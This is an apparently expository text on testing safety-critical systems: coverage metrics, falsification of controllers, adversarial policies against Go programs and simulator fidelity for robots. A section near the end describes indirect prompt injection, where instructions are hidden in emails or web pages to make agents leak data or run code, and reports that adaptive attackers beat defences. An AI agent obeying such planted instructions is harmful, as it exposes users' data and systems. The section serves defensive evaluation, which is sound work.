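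Nobody can list the scenarios in area 3, so it is hard to decide when to stop testing. Cui, Wu and colleagues propose stopping when recent runs have added little coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate has a narrow enough margin of error, simulator errors are rare, and no required condition is missing from the tests. Meeting these criteria suggests that more tests of the same sort would be unproductive. It does not show that area 3 is empty, because the tests might never produce a scenario that depends on an unlisted factor, such as umbrellas.

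### Whether coverage measures safety

For ordinary software, engineers often report *code coverage*, the share of a program that the tests have run. Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, which runs the same code for almost any input. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Neuron coverage from a standard set of 10,000 test images differed across three networks that read handwritten digits, at 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%.

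Neuron coverage doesn't measure whether a network's answers are right, so high coverage can't show that the network is safe. Most of the evidence also suggests that coverage is a poor guide to how many faults a test suite will find or how robust the network is. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding on robustness in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several measures with the number of faults found and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator. Earlier studies summarised in *D-Score* (2023) found that increasing neuron coverage can even lead to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs.

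Some evidence supports the other side, mostly for particular measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 19 empirical studies. In one that compared suites of equal size, *surprise coverage*, which measures how far a network's activity departs from its activity in training, rose with the share of inputs that caused errors. Neuron coverage did not, though it rose with the variety of objects in the suite, which hardly affected surprise coverage. The survey also mentions work on learned controllers in which higher coverage went with lower reward, so seeking coverage may help testers find weak spots in such controllers.

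*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that coverage-driven tests find fewer defects than gradient-based attacks, which calculate the most damaging small changes to an input. However, retraining with the gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found. The two methods evidently find different defects, so there is a case for using both.

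Newer measures can also have problems. *Neural Coverage*, from 2023, is based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuron that outputs +10 and −10 in two tests, for a variance of 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce the variance to 62.5, so extra testing lowers the score. The designers ignore any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the +5 and −5 tests come first and 100 if they come last.

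The safest use of a coverage figure is to find gaps in the test suite, such as the lack of any test that combines low cooling with a slow valve. Even if every listed pair has a test, the suite may have other kinds of gaps, and the plan may have failed half of the tests.

### What 150 scripted cases can show

Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues (2026), in *AdvPlan-Bench*, built a suite for plans that face an opponent. It has 150 invented scenarios, 30 from each of five templates such as a humanitarian evacuation. The Blue side has a fixed plan, and the Red side draws k random responses and uses the best. Each plan's quality is

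q = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

and Blue's advantage is (q_blue − q_red + 2)/4, so 0.5 means that the sides are level. Blue's advantage fell from 0.518 against a single response to 0.480 against the best of 16. In a separate, simplified simulation, Blue won 90% of contests against one response and 82% against the best of eight.

These results support the modest claim that how good a plan looks depends on how many responses its opponent may try. Reports of such tests should state that number. But the set-up almost guarantees the fall in advantage, because the best of 16 draws can't be worse than the first. The formula also has no term for whether Red's plan counters Blue's.

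The win rates are weak evidence about plans in general. With eight responses, Blue won every maritime and humanitarian contest but only 47% of those in the mixed template, so different proportions of the templates would have produced a different average. The 150 cases are closer to five situations with variations than to 150 independent ones. Kapanova and colleagues state that the benchmark provides no evidence about the quality of real decisions.

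Their most useful finding may be a bug that made the program ignore one of its settings. The setting controlled how each scenario was framed, for instance in Blue's favour, but the program stored it and never used it. A sensitivity test revealed the bug by showing that changing the setting had exactly zero effect. After the fix, the measured effect was 0.066. A tester can catch this kind of mistake by pushing each factor to an extreme and checking that something in the run changes.

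A scripted suite works well for comparing two planners, or two versions of one planner, on the same cases. Vyas and colleagues recommend replaying recorded faults whenever the language model in a plant changes, and accepting the new model only if the validator still passes its plans. Like the robot arms' average scores, the suite's failure rate predicts failures in use only if the mix of cases matches the mix the planner meets in use.

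### Failures too implausible to count

A failure in an unusual state may be caused by the simulator. Cui, Wu and colleagues distinguish a collision with a driver who plausibly fails to give way from an artefact such as an emergency stop caused by a disconnected road in the simulated map. Of 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator, they judged 690 to be artefacts, 230 to be valid failures of the driving system, and 299 to be realistic close calls.

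Choosing 100 of these events purely for coverage gave 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. A rule that also weighed risk and realism, and penalised artefacts, gave 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with nearly the same coverage. The second rule was given artefact scores, so the comparison shows that judging validity is worthwhile but doesn't show that a program can do it unaided.

For the reactor, a test with 60 kW of cooling and no coolant flow is contradictory, and the tester should remove it. A test with 20 kW of cooling is possible but far outside the operating range. The 55% plan fails this test, but the tester should make sure that the fallback shuts off the feed in time rather than reject the plan for ordinary use. A failure inside the operating range counts even if it is unlikely, though its likelihood affects how much weight it should get. Rarity is a poor reason to discount a state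 that an attacker could cause, because an attacker who controls two sensors can produce readings that don't appear in ten years of plant records.

The people who know the plant and answer for accidents there should set these rules before they see the results. The developers of the plan generator can advise, but they have an interest in calling a failure unrealistic. Written rules still leave room for disagreement. When Cui, Wu and colleagues audited 141 of their labels, exact agreement was only 41%, mainly because of disputes over which failures were duplicates, though there were none over which events were artefacts. Discarded failures should stay in the record with the reason for discarding them, so that someone can reopen the case if a state judged impossible occurs at the plant.

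## Searching for counterexamples

The 55% reactor plan fails inside its operating range. With 57 kW of cooling and a feed valve that responds two minutes late, the temperature misses its 30-minute deadline. A little arithmetic was enough to find that failure, but nobody can do the same arithmetic for a learned controller, so testers use a program to search for failures. Engineers call this *falsification*. Given a specification and a system it can run, the program looks for a starting state and a course of events that make the system violate the specification.

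A plain "pass" gives such a program no hint about where to look next, so most programs compute a *robustness value*, ρ, for each rollout. ρ is positive if the rollout satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin by which it does so. Falsification then becomes a search for the starting state and inputs that give the lowest ρ, and the search can stop as soon as ρ drops below zero.

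### Turning a rule into a number

Testers usually write the specification in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a form of temporal logic for quantities such as speed or temperature. Its simplest statements compare a quantity with a limit at one moment. "The speed v is at most 120" has the robustness value 120 − v(t) at time t. Two operators extend a statement φ over the period from a to b:

ρ(always φ) = min of ρ(φ, t) for t from a to b

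ρ(eventually φ) = max of ρ(φ, t) for t from a to b

"Always" uses the minimum because a rule holds throughout only if it holds at the worst moment. "Eventually" uses the maximum because the rule needs to hold at only one moment. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller value, and "or" takes the larger. The earlier rule allows two aircraft to be close horizontally or vertically but not both, so its value at each moment is the larger of dₕ − 500 and dᵥ − 100. If the aircraft are 300 feet apart horizontally and 400 feet apart vertically, the value is the larger of −200 and 300, a margin of 300 feet.

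Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through an example with a simulated car that has an automatic transmission. Its speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds, so

ρ = min of (120 − v(t)) for t from 0 to 20 = 120 − (top speed in the first 20 seconds)

The car starts at rest. The search chooses the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments over 50 seconds and the brake at three, and the simulator draws smooth curves between these ten values. Full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, so ρ is about +0.4. The throttle starts closing after the third moment, at 16.7 seconds, and the speed passes 120 only after 20 seconds, when the rule no longer applies. Full throttle throughout gives a top speed of 120.2 in the same period, so ρ is about −0.2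 and the input is a counterexample.

### Where the score helps and where it misleads

A score can reduce the number of runs needed to find a failure. In the reactor example, cooling varies between 57 and 63 kW, the valve delay varies between zero and two minutes, and the score is the number of minutes to spare before the deadline. Only about 2% of the combinations fail, so a program that picks them at random needs about 49 runs on average to find a failure. A program that uses the score to choose its next run could reach a failure in three runs. The expected conditions, 60 kW and no delay, leave 30 minutes to spare. A two-minute delay cuts this to 14 minutes, and also lowering the cooling to 57 kW brings the score to −13, which is a failure.

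The same program could also get stuck. With no delay, no surplus heat builds up, so the score is 30 minutes at every cooling level in the range. If the program varied the cooling first, the score would not change, and the program might start varying other factors instead. Flat stretches like this are common when a quantity takes only a few values. The transmission benchmark has four rules about gear changes, and their scores tend to stay at fixed levels such as 0.5. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' method found no violation of two of these rules in their main comparison with other tools.

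Quantities on different scales cause another problem. One rule for the transmission requires that if the engine stays at or below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the road speed must stay at or below 35 for the first four. An "if A, then B" rule holds when A is false or B is true, so

ρ = max(top engine speed − 3,000, 35 − top road speed in the first four seconds)

If the engine speed peaks at 4,500, ρ is 1,500 whether the car reaches a speed of 20 or 40. The score doesn't reflect road speed until the engine speed is almost down to its limit. Rescaling the quantities helps, but Corso and colleagues point out that this requires knowing their ranges, which testers may not know in advance.

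A low score also doesn't mean that a failure is likely. The search may return a bizarre sequence of events when a much more ordinary one would also cause a failure. Corso and colleagues treat finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of any failure as separate tasks.

### Choosing the next run

The simplest method is *random search*, which draws every test independently. It needs no score and covers the whole range of inputs, but Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, notes that it is bad at finding counterexamples that occupy only a small part of that range. Other methods, such as genetic algorithms and the cross-entropy method, keep the most dangerous inputs found so far and try variations on them. The planners in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* used the cross-entropy method to look for good plans.

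*Bayesian optimisation* builds a statistical model that estimates the score of every untested input and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then tests an input whose score might be low, because the estimate is either low or uncertain. This is useful when each simulation takes so much computing time that only a few can be run. However, the method works poorly when inputs have many variables, and rules with several parts can break its assumption that similar inputs have similar scores.

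*Tree search* builds rollouts in pieces. If the simulator can save and restore its state, the program can return to a moment when the car almost hit something and try several continuations without repeating the drive up to that point. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy to observe the situation and pick the next disturbance, rewarding it for causing a failure. Training can take many runs, but the resulting policy reacts to what the system does.

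*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) compared four of these approaches on a simulated car. A neural network steered the car along a winding track using images from a small camera, and each method searched for positions of three round obstacles that would make it crash. Testers can't choose the camera images directly, because each image depends on where the car has driven. Elimelech and colleagues therefore varied the scene and let the simulator produce the images. The table gives averages over 20 searches for each method, up to the first crash.

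| Search method | Scenes tested | Controller decisions simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random placement | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Tree search without a score | 135 | 7,192 |
| Tree search with a score | 89 | 4,524 |

The tree search starts from a scene it has already tested and moves some of the obstacles. If only the last obstacle moves, the early part of the drive stays the same and needs no new simulation. This reuse let the tree search without a score test more scenes than Bayesian optimisation while simulating fewer decisions. The version with a score usually continues from drives that came close to a crash, and spends a fifth of its steps exploring unfamiliar scenes.

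These figures come from one controller on one track. Elimelech and colleagues also had to adapt the problem for Bayesian optimisation, which they ran with a software package's default settings, so the methods could rank differently elsewhere. The best method tested about half as many scenes as random placement, a useful but modest reduction. The controller had trained on random placements until it seemed to have mastered them, but it still crashed in roughly one random scene in 182.

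A *surrogate model* can save more time when simulations are slow. The program learns a fast approximation of the system from a few runs, searches the approximation for an input that causes a failure, and then tries that input on the system itself. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) fit a neural network to recorded runs, convert it into a short formula and calculate the input that would break the rule being tested most severely. They tested this on a neural-network controller that levitates a magnet above a coil. For two of three rules, the method found a counterexample in every attempt, within four rounds. For the third, it succeeded in six out of ten attempts and needed 4.8 experiments on average.

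### A language model that looks for failures

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model to search for counterexamples. Their program, LLM-Falsifier, gives the model the rule, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of the last ten runs, including the moment that determined each score. The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the loop repeats until ρ is negative or the limit of 100 simulations is reached.

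They tested LLM-Falsifier with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, now an old model, on 21 specifications from ARCH-COMP, a competition for falsification tools. They ranked methods by how many of ten attempts found a counterexample, then by the average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 specifications, including two ties. On six of those 14, its first input was a counterexample in all ten attempts. The table shows some of its best and worst results. The competition tools and random search could use up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, and the averages cover only successful attempts.

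| Specification | LLM-Falsifier | Best tool in the 2025 competition | Random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car: speed at most 120 for 20 seconds | 1.0 | 4.8 | none found |
| Car: low engine speed implies low road speed | 3.3 | 7.4 | 74.4 |
| Car: a rule about gear changes | none found | 8.7 | 923 (one attempt in ten) |
| Magnet: position settles near its target | 97 (one attempt in ten) | 2.0 | 38.6 |
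| Steam condenser | none found | 45.1 | none found |

The best tool in all five rows is FReaK, which uses a surrogate model. An ordinary optimisation program has no information before its first run, while a language model starts with general knowledge, such as what a throttle does. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps, using a smaller model, GPT-5-nano. Given only numbered inputs and scores, it needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the 120 speed limit, and it failed in one attempt out of ten. Given the rule and the names, it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average.

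But names can't explain all of the model's success. On one of the magnet specifications, GPT-5-nano's first guess was a counterexample in every attempt, even without names, while random search found none in ten attempts. The model may have guessed better than random search because language models favour regular patterns.

The method was far less reliable than random search on the magnet's settling rule. The names in that benchmark give fewer clues about what would make the controller fail. The language model is also slow. On the transmission benchmark, a round with GPT-5-mini took 82 seconds on average. If a simulation takes a tenth of a second, random search could try 820 inputs in that time. A language model is therefore most useful when each simulation is slow and the inputs have meanings it can reason about.

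### Counterexamples that exist only in the simulator

A falsification program that searches a surrogate model for the lowest score tends to find conditions in which the model's errors make the score too low. This is the reverse of the optimizer's curse, in which a planner tends to choose plans that its model scores too highly. The search may therefore return a *spurious counterexample*, a violation that occurs in the model but not in the system it represents.

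Kötz and colleagues list several causes. The surrogate may have learned little about the states where the violation seems to occur, because none of the recorded runs went there. The calculation may also use time steps that are too coarse. A third cause is their smooth substitute for the minimum, which they need because the exact minimum changes too abruptly for their optimisation method:

min(a₁, …, aₘ) ≈ −(1/k) log(e^(−ka₁) + … + e^(−kaₘ))

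With the paper's setting of k = 2, the approximation combines two margins of 0.2 into −0.15, so a rule that holds at both moments appears to fail. A larger k makes it more accurate but the optimisation harder.

The remedy is to run every candidate counterexample on the system itself. If the rule holds there, the counterexample is spurious, and Kötz and colleagues add the run to the training data and fit the surrogate again. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) instead add a constraint that stops their search from returning the same spurious counterexample. This is quicker than retraining, but the surrogate remains wrong about similar inputs.

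In these experiments, "the system itself" was also a simulation. For a real plant, someone has to check the counterexample against the plant. If the reactor's digital twin wrongly takes 6 kW off the cooling whenever the cooling water is below 12 °C, a search will find those conditions, and the 55% plan will overheat in the simulation. An operator can check the twin by running the real reactor safely with water that cold and measuring how much heat the cooling removes, but nobody should try to overheat the reactor. Until the cooling has been measured, the counterexample is a reason to hold the plan back, but not proof that the plan is bad.

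Counterexamples can also turn up by accident. Kötz and colleagues' optimisation sometimes broke down before reaching a solution, but the unfinished input still violated the rule when they ran it on the system. They did not count these cases as successes, which is fair when comparing methods. Someone deciding whether to use the controller should count them, because the controller did fail.

### When a search finds nothing

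One confirmed counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens, but not a claim that failures occur less than once in a thousand runs, because the failure rate depends on how often the conditions behind the counterexample arise. A search that finds no counterexample is much weaker evidence that a claim is true, since it shows only that none turned up within that search's budget and the ranges it covered.

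For the gear rule in the table, for example, LLM-Falsifier found no violation in ten attempts of 100 simulations each, but FReaK found one in each of its ten attempts, after fewer than nine simulations on average. An engineer who knew that LLM-Falsifier was the best method on most of the benchmark might have taken its result as a sign that the system followed the rule. The steam condenser is a stronger warning against this inference, because random search found nothing there either, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

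Waga describes the lack of information after a failed search as a big problem and proposes a method that builds a simplified model of the system from the test runs. The method checks the rule against every possible behaviour of the model, then looks for differences between the model and the system. If it finds none, it reports that the rule holds. Waga warns that this verdict can be wrong, because the search for differences can miss some. Engineers can still use the model to see what was learned about the system and to check other rules.

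A tester can check how good a search is by planting a known fault. For the reactor, this could be a version of the plan that fails only at 62 kW of cooling with a valve delay of one minute. If the search misses that failure, finding none in the real plan is only weak evidence that the plan works. Using several methods also helps if they have different weaknesses, as FReaK and LLM-Falsifier evidently do. Even several searches that find no failure don't prove that the plan works, although counterexamples can help to build a proof.

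### Opponents that learn

Unlike weather or worn valves, an opponent tries to make a plan fail and can learn from each attempt. The clearest evidence on such opponents comes from the board game Go, in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and played far better than any human.

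The attackers trained a second program, an *adversarial policy*, purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's neural network on any board position but could not see the numbers inside it. When their program looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The program trained first against weak early versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

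So they trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a much worse weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough for superhuman play. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

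The adversary was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs, so KataGo's training against ever stronger opponents hadn't revealed the weakness. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited it in about three years of public use either. A Go expert on their team then learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The expert also beat another program, Leela Zero, so an attacker can study one system closely and use what they learn against another that they can't inspect.

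### Defending against yesterday's attack

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move.

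*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence again, along with two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The attackers trained a new adversary against each defended program. The 27% figure in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work by the research group FAR.AI.

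| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences raised the computing power needed for an attack, but none of them made KataGo safe from a newly trained attacker. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had already seen. Another new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

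Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. To a human player, the differences are subtle and no variant is much harder to stop than another. The networks had apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than rings in general. An engineer who repairs a controller after finding a counterexample should expect the fix to be similarly narrow and search again, because replaying the old counterexample only shows that the controller now handles that one.

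These results concern Go programs from 2022 to 2024, nearly all of which had learned by self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may partly explain the results, since a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore unusual strategies. They did not test methods that train against a varied population of opponents.

An opponent also needs sensible limits. In a game where two agents share a goal, the easiest way for an adversary to lower the score is to stop cooperating. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows that an unrestricted adversary in a coin-collecting game collected no coins, so every partner scored zero. Similarly, a simulated operator who shuts off all the cooling would defeat any reactor plan and reveal nothing about it. The paper's method requires the adversary to play in a way that would make sense with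 some partner. In a cooking game, this adversary found that its partner always tried to pass it clockwise, and blocked the partner by trying to pass counterclockwise, a real weakness that an ordinary teammate could also trigger.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game situations that a program handles badly, without training an opponent. It uses the same family of methods as MAP-Elites, so it collects a varied set of failures. MADRID is faster than training an opponent, but it doesn't look for a strategy that leads to those situations.

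### Planted instructions and attackers who adapt

In *agent hijacking*, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language-model agent may read, such as an email or a web page. NIST, the US standards agency, lists stealing the user's sensitive data and running malicious code among the attacker's possible goals. Testers can plant such instructions in fake emails in a sandbox and count how often the agent obeys them.

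Many benchmarks test every agent against the same fixed set of planted instructions. A good score shows that the agent resists those particular texts, but a real attacker can watch an attempt fail, change something and try again. Extra attempts help even an attacker who learns nothing from them, as with the random opponents in *AdvPlan-Bench*, and an attacker who learns from the failures can do better.

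*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of defences, comparing the best fixed attack on each with the best adaptive attack, which could observe the results of its attempts. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the adaptive attacks' average was 11.5 percentage points higher. Up to half of the adaptive attacks succeeded against some defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks.

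In *AutoDojo* (2026), the attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked. One filter blocked every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Some defences still provided protection against adaptive attacks, especially those built into the design of the whole system rather than into a prompt or a filter. An adaptive test can therefore separate stronger defences from weaker ones that perform just as well against fixed attacks.

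Fixed tests can also exaggerate the differences between defences. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) tested agents that must follow a company's rules when dealing with customers. The better defences kept their lead against simulated users who had no strategy, however many attempts the users made. But when attackers knew the rules and planned around them, even the best defence failed more than 80% of the time within four attempts, nearly as often as the weaker ones.

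A set of attacks also becomes outdated. Gray Swan organised a competition to attack agents based on 13 models, then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all of them. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13, worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. A newer model may therefore score well on an old set mainly because its attacks were designed for weaker models. NIST saw the same problem with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, but it was far more vulnerable to new attacks that testers developed specifically for it.

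The title of *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives the reason for adaptive testing, which is that an attacker can study a defence after the defender has committed to it. But an adaptive test is a search, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method that helps agents resist planted instructions, describes an attempt to test the method with an attacker that learns from a score. For most combinations of model and defence, the score stayed at exactly zero, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* therefore limits its claims to fixed attacks, on the grounds that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

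## How far sandbox results carry over to reality

The results of even a thorough search for failures depend on the sandbox's *fidelity*, or how closely it reproduces what would happen in reality. No single number measures fidelity, because a simulator may rank plans correctly without predicting how often each one succeeds, and it may predict success rates well without reproducing the most important failure.

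Suppose the damaged reactor really has 54 kW of cooling, but its digital twin still assumes 60. Here is how three plans would fare.

| Throughput | Spare cooling in the twin | Real spare cooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 kW | 4 kW |
| 55% | 5 kW | −1 kW |
| 58% | 2 kW | −4 kW |

The twin ranks the plans perfectly, and its margins have a correlation of 1 with the real ones. But every margin is 6 kW too high, so all three plans pass in the twin, and two of them overheat the real reactor. An operator who measured the real cooling once could subtract the 6 kW and get every margin right. But correcting the cooling would not reveal failures caused by a sticking feed valve if the twin doesn't simulate sticking.

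### Ranking robot controllers in generated video

To build a conventional robot simulator, someone has to model every object and its physics. A video-generating model avoids much of this work. It takes the current camera images and the controller's next movements, and generates what the cameras would show afterwards. The controller reacts to the generated images, and the cycle repeats.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that Google DeepMind built from the video model Veo 2 and checked against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. In normal conditions, eight versions of a controller attempted five kinds of task in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted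 success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low, so a developer could use it to pick the best version, but not to find out how often that version would succeed.

To score a ranking, the team used the *mean maximum rank violation*:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · wᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of controllers, R is a controller's real success rate, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator ranks controllers i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A wrong ordering is penalized more when the two controllers' real success rates are further apart.

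For out-of-distribution tests, an image-editing model added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up to the starting photograph. The researchers then built the same scenes with real objects. For the best controller, the simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would reduce performance the least, coloured cloths more and unfamiliar objects the most. The MMRV across these conditions was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86, though the predicted success rates were again too low. The simulator also compared five controllers well in scenes with toys or cloths. Comparing them on unfamiliar objects was harder because all five rarely succeeded.

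More recently, *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports even closer agreement. It simulated 4,186 runs of eight controllers from RoboArena, a large comparison of robot controllers, starting from the opening images of real trials. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard, and agreement improved with more trials. The whole evaluation took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

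These correlations depend on which controllers the tester compares. Quevedo and colleagues trained their video simulator, also known as WorldGym, partly on runs by OpenVLA. They then added random noise to OpenVLA's actions so that the actions no longer resembled the training data. The true values in the table come from the LIBERO simulator, which stood in for reality. The first row is a plain average over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

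| Controller | Predicted success | True success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| With a little noise | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| With more noise | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| With the most noise | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The simulator ranks the three noisy versions correctly, so their MMRV is 0. Adding the original controller raises the MMRV to 0.29, because the simulator ranks a version that almost never works above one that succeeds two times in three. The prediction of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.15, so another set of runs might restore the right order, but the simulator still fails to reproduce the true gap of 58 percentage points between the two versions. A developer who compares a familiar controller with a new one that moves differently could get a result biased towards the new one. A planner that searches a learned simulator for high scores exploits the same kind of error.

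### Whether the dangerous failure appears

Choromanski and colleagues also used their simulator for safety tests that could injure someone if run on a real robot. They generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, and kept only those in which the robot needed both the picture and the instruction to act safely. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close it. The team repeated these scenes with real props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

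The simulator can therefore reproduce some dangerous failures that nobody programmed into it. But these examples don't show how many simulated failures would be false alarms or how many real failures the simulator would miss, so a simulated scene in which nothing goes wrong is weak evidence that the real scene is safe.

Video models are also weakest at simulating contact between objects, which is how a robot can do much of its damage. In one Veo run, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another. In the simulator that Quevedo and colleagues built, an orange vanished. If a cup disappears just before the robot puts it down, a judge who records only success or failure will count the simulator's error as the controller's failure.

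Jeon and colleagues address this with a scale from 0 to 5. A language model that can interpret images looks for simulator errors in the view from the robot's wrist and judges progress from two fixed cameras. The controller gets credit for what it achieved before the video went wrong. This ranks controllers more fairly but leaves the end of the task untested, so a controller that would have smashed the cup on the table still gets points for picking it up.

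Visual realism is also no evidence that a simulation models forces correctly. Singh and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a robot that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact in reality. The simulation used an idealised gripper and a clock that never ran late. They ask for separate evidence about each physical effect a claim depends on, such as force measurements for a claim about contact and records of delays for a claim about timing. An operator worried about a slow feed valve would need to time the real valve, even if the twin models the chemistry well.

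### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A simulator with a consistent error can still be useful if someone measures the error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robots with a method named SureSim. They draw a large set of test conditions, simulate all of them, and also run a random few on the real robot. The estimate of the robot's real average score is

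(average simulated score over all conditions) + (average of real score minus simulated score over the paired conditions)

Suppose the simulated average is 0.50 over 760 conditions, and in the 60 that also had a real trial, the real robot's score was on average 0.12 higher than the simulated one. The estimate is then 0.62. SureSim also calculates a confidence interval, a range that contains the true average at least 90% of the time at the setting used here. This guarantee holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, as long as the conditions are a random sample of those the robot will meet. It therefore doesn't cover conditions that an opponent picks.

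A poor simulator makes the range wider, and may make it wider than the real trials alone would. The simulation helps only if the differences between paired scores vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores both have variance σ² and their correlation across the paired conditions is ρ, the variance of the difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

This is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. Here ρ is the correlation between individual trials, which is a much harder test than the correlation between the average scores of eight controllers. A simulator could get every controller's average right even if its failures occur in different trials from the real ones.

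The experiments used a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One controller had learned only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and the researchers tested how well it handled the other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects to 60 real ones narrowed the range from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over a quarter fewer hardware trials than real trials alone would need to get an equally narrow range. For a version of π0 with a correlation of 0.59, it needed just over a fifth fewer.

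When Badithela and colleagues then left out the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation dropped to −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped. It had apparently predicted that the hard position would be harder than the others, but not which objects would cause trouble in the easy ones. A simulator that gives useful predictions over one range of conditions can therefore be useless over a slightly narrower range, even with the same robot and controller.

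Adding simulated trials also stops helping fairly soon. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated trials, the range had stopped narrowing by about 5,000, because the remaining uncertainty came from the small number of real trials. The experiments also met the random-sample requirement only approximately, since most of the extra simulated objects had no real counterpart and came from a separate collection. The result is also an average, so a robot with a score of 0.62 might still drop every glass.

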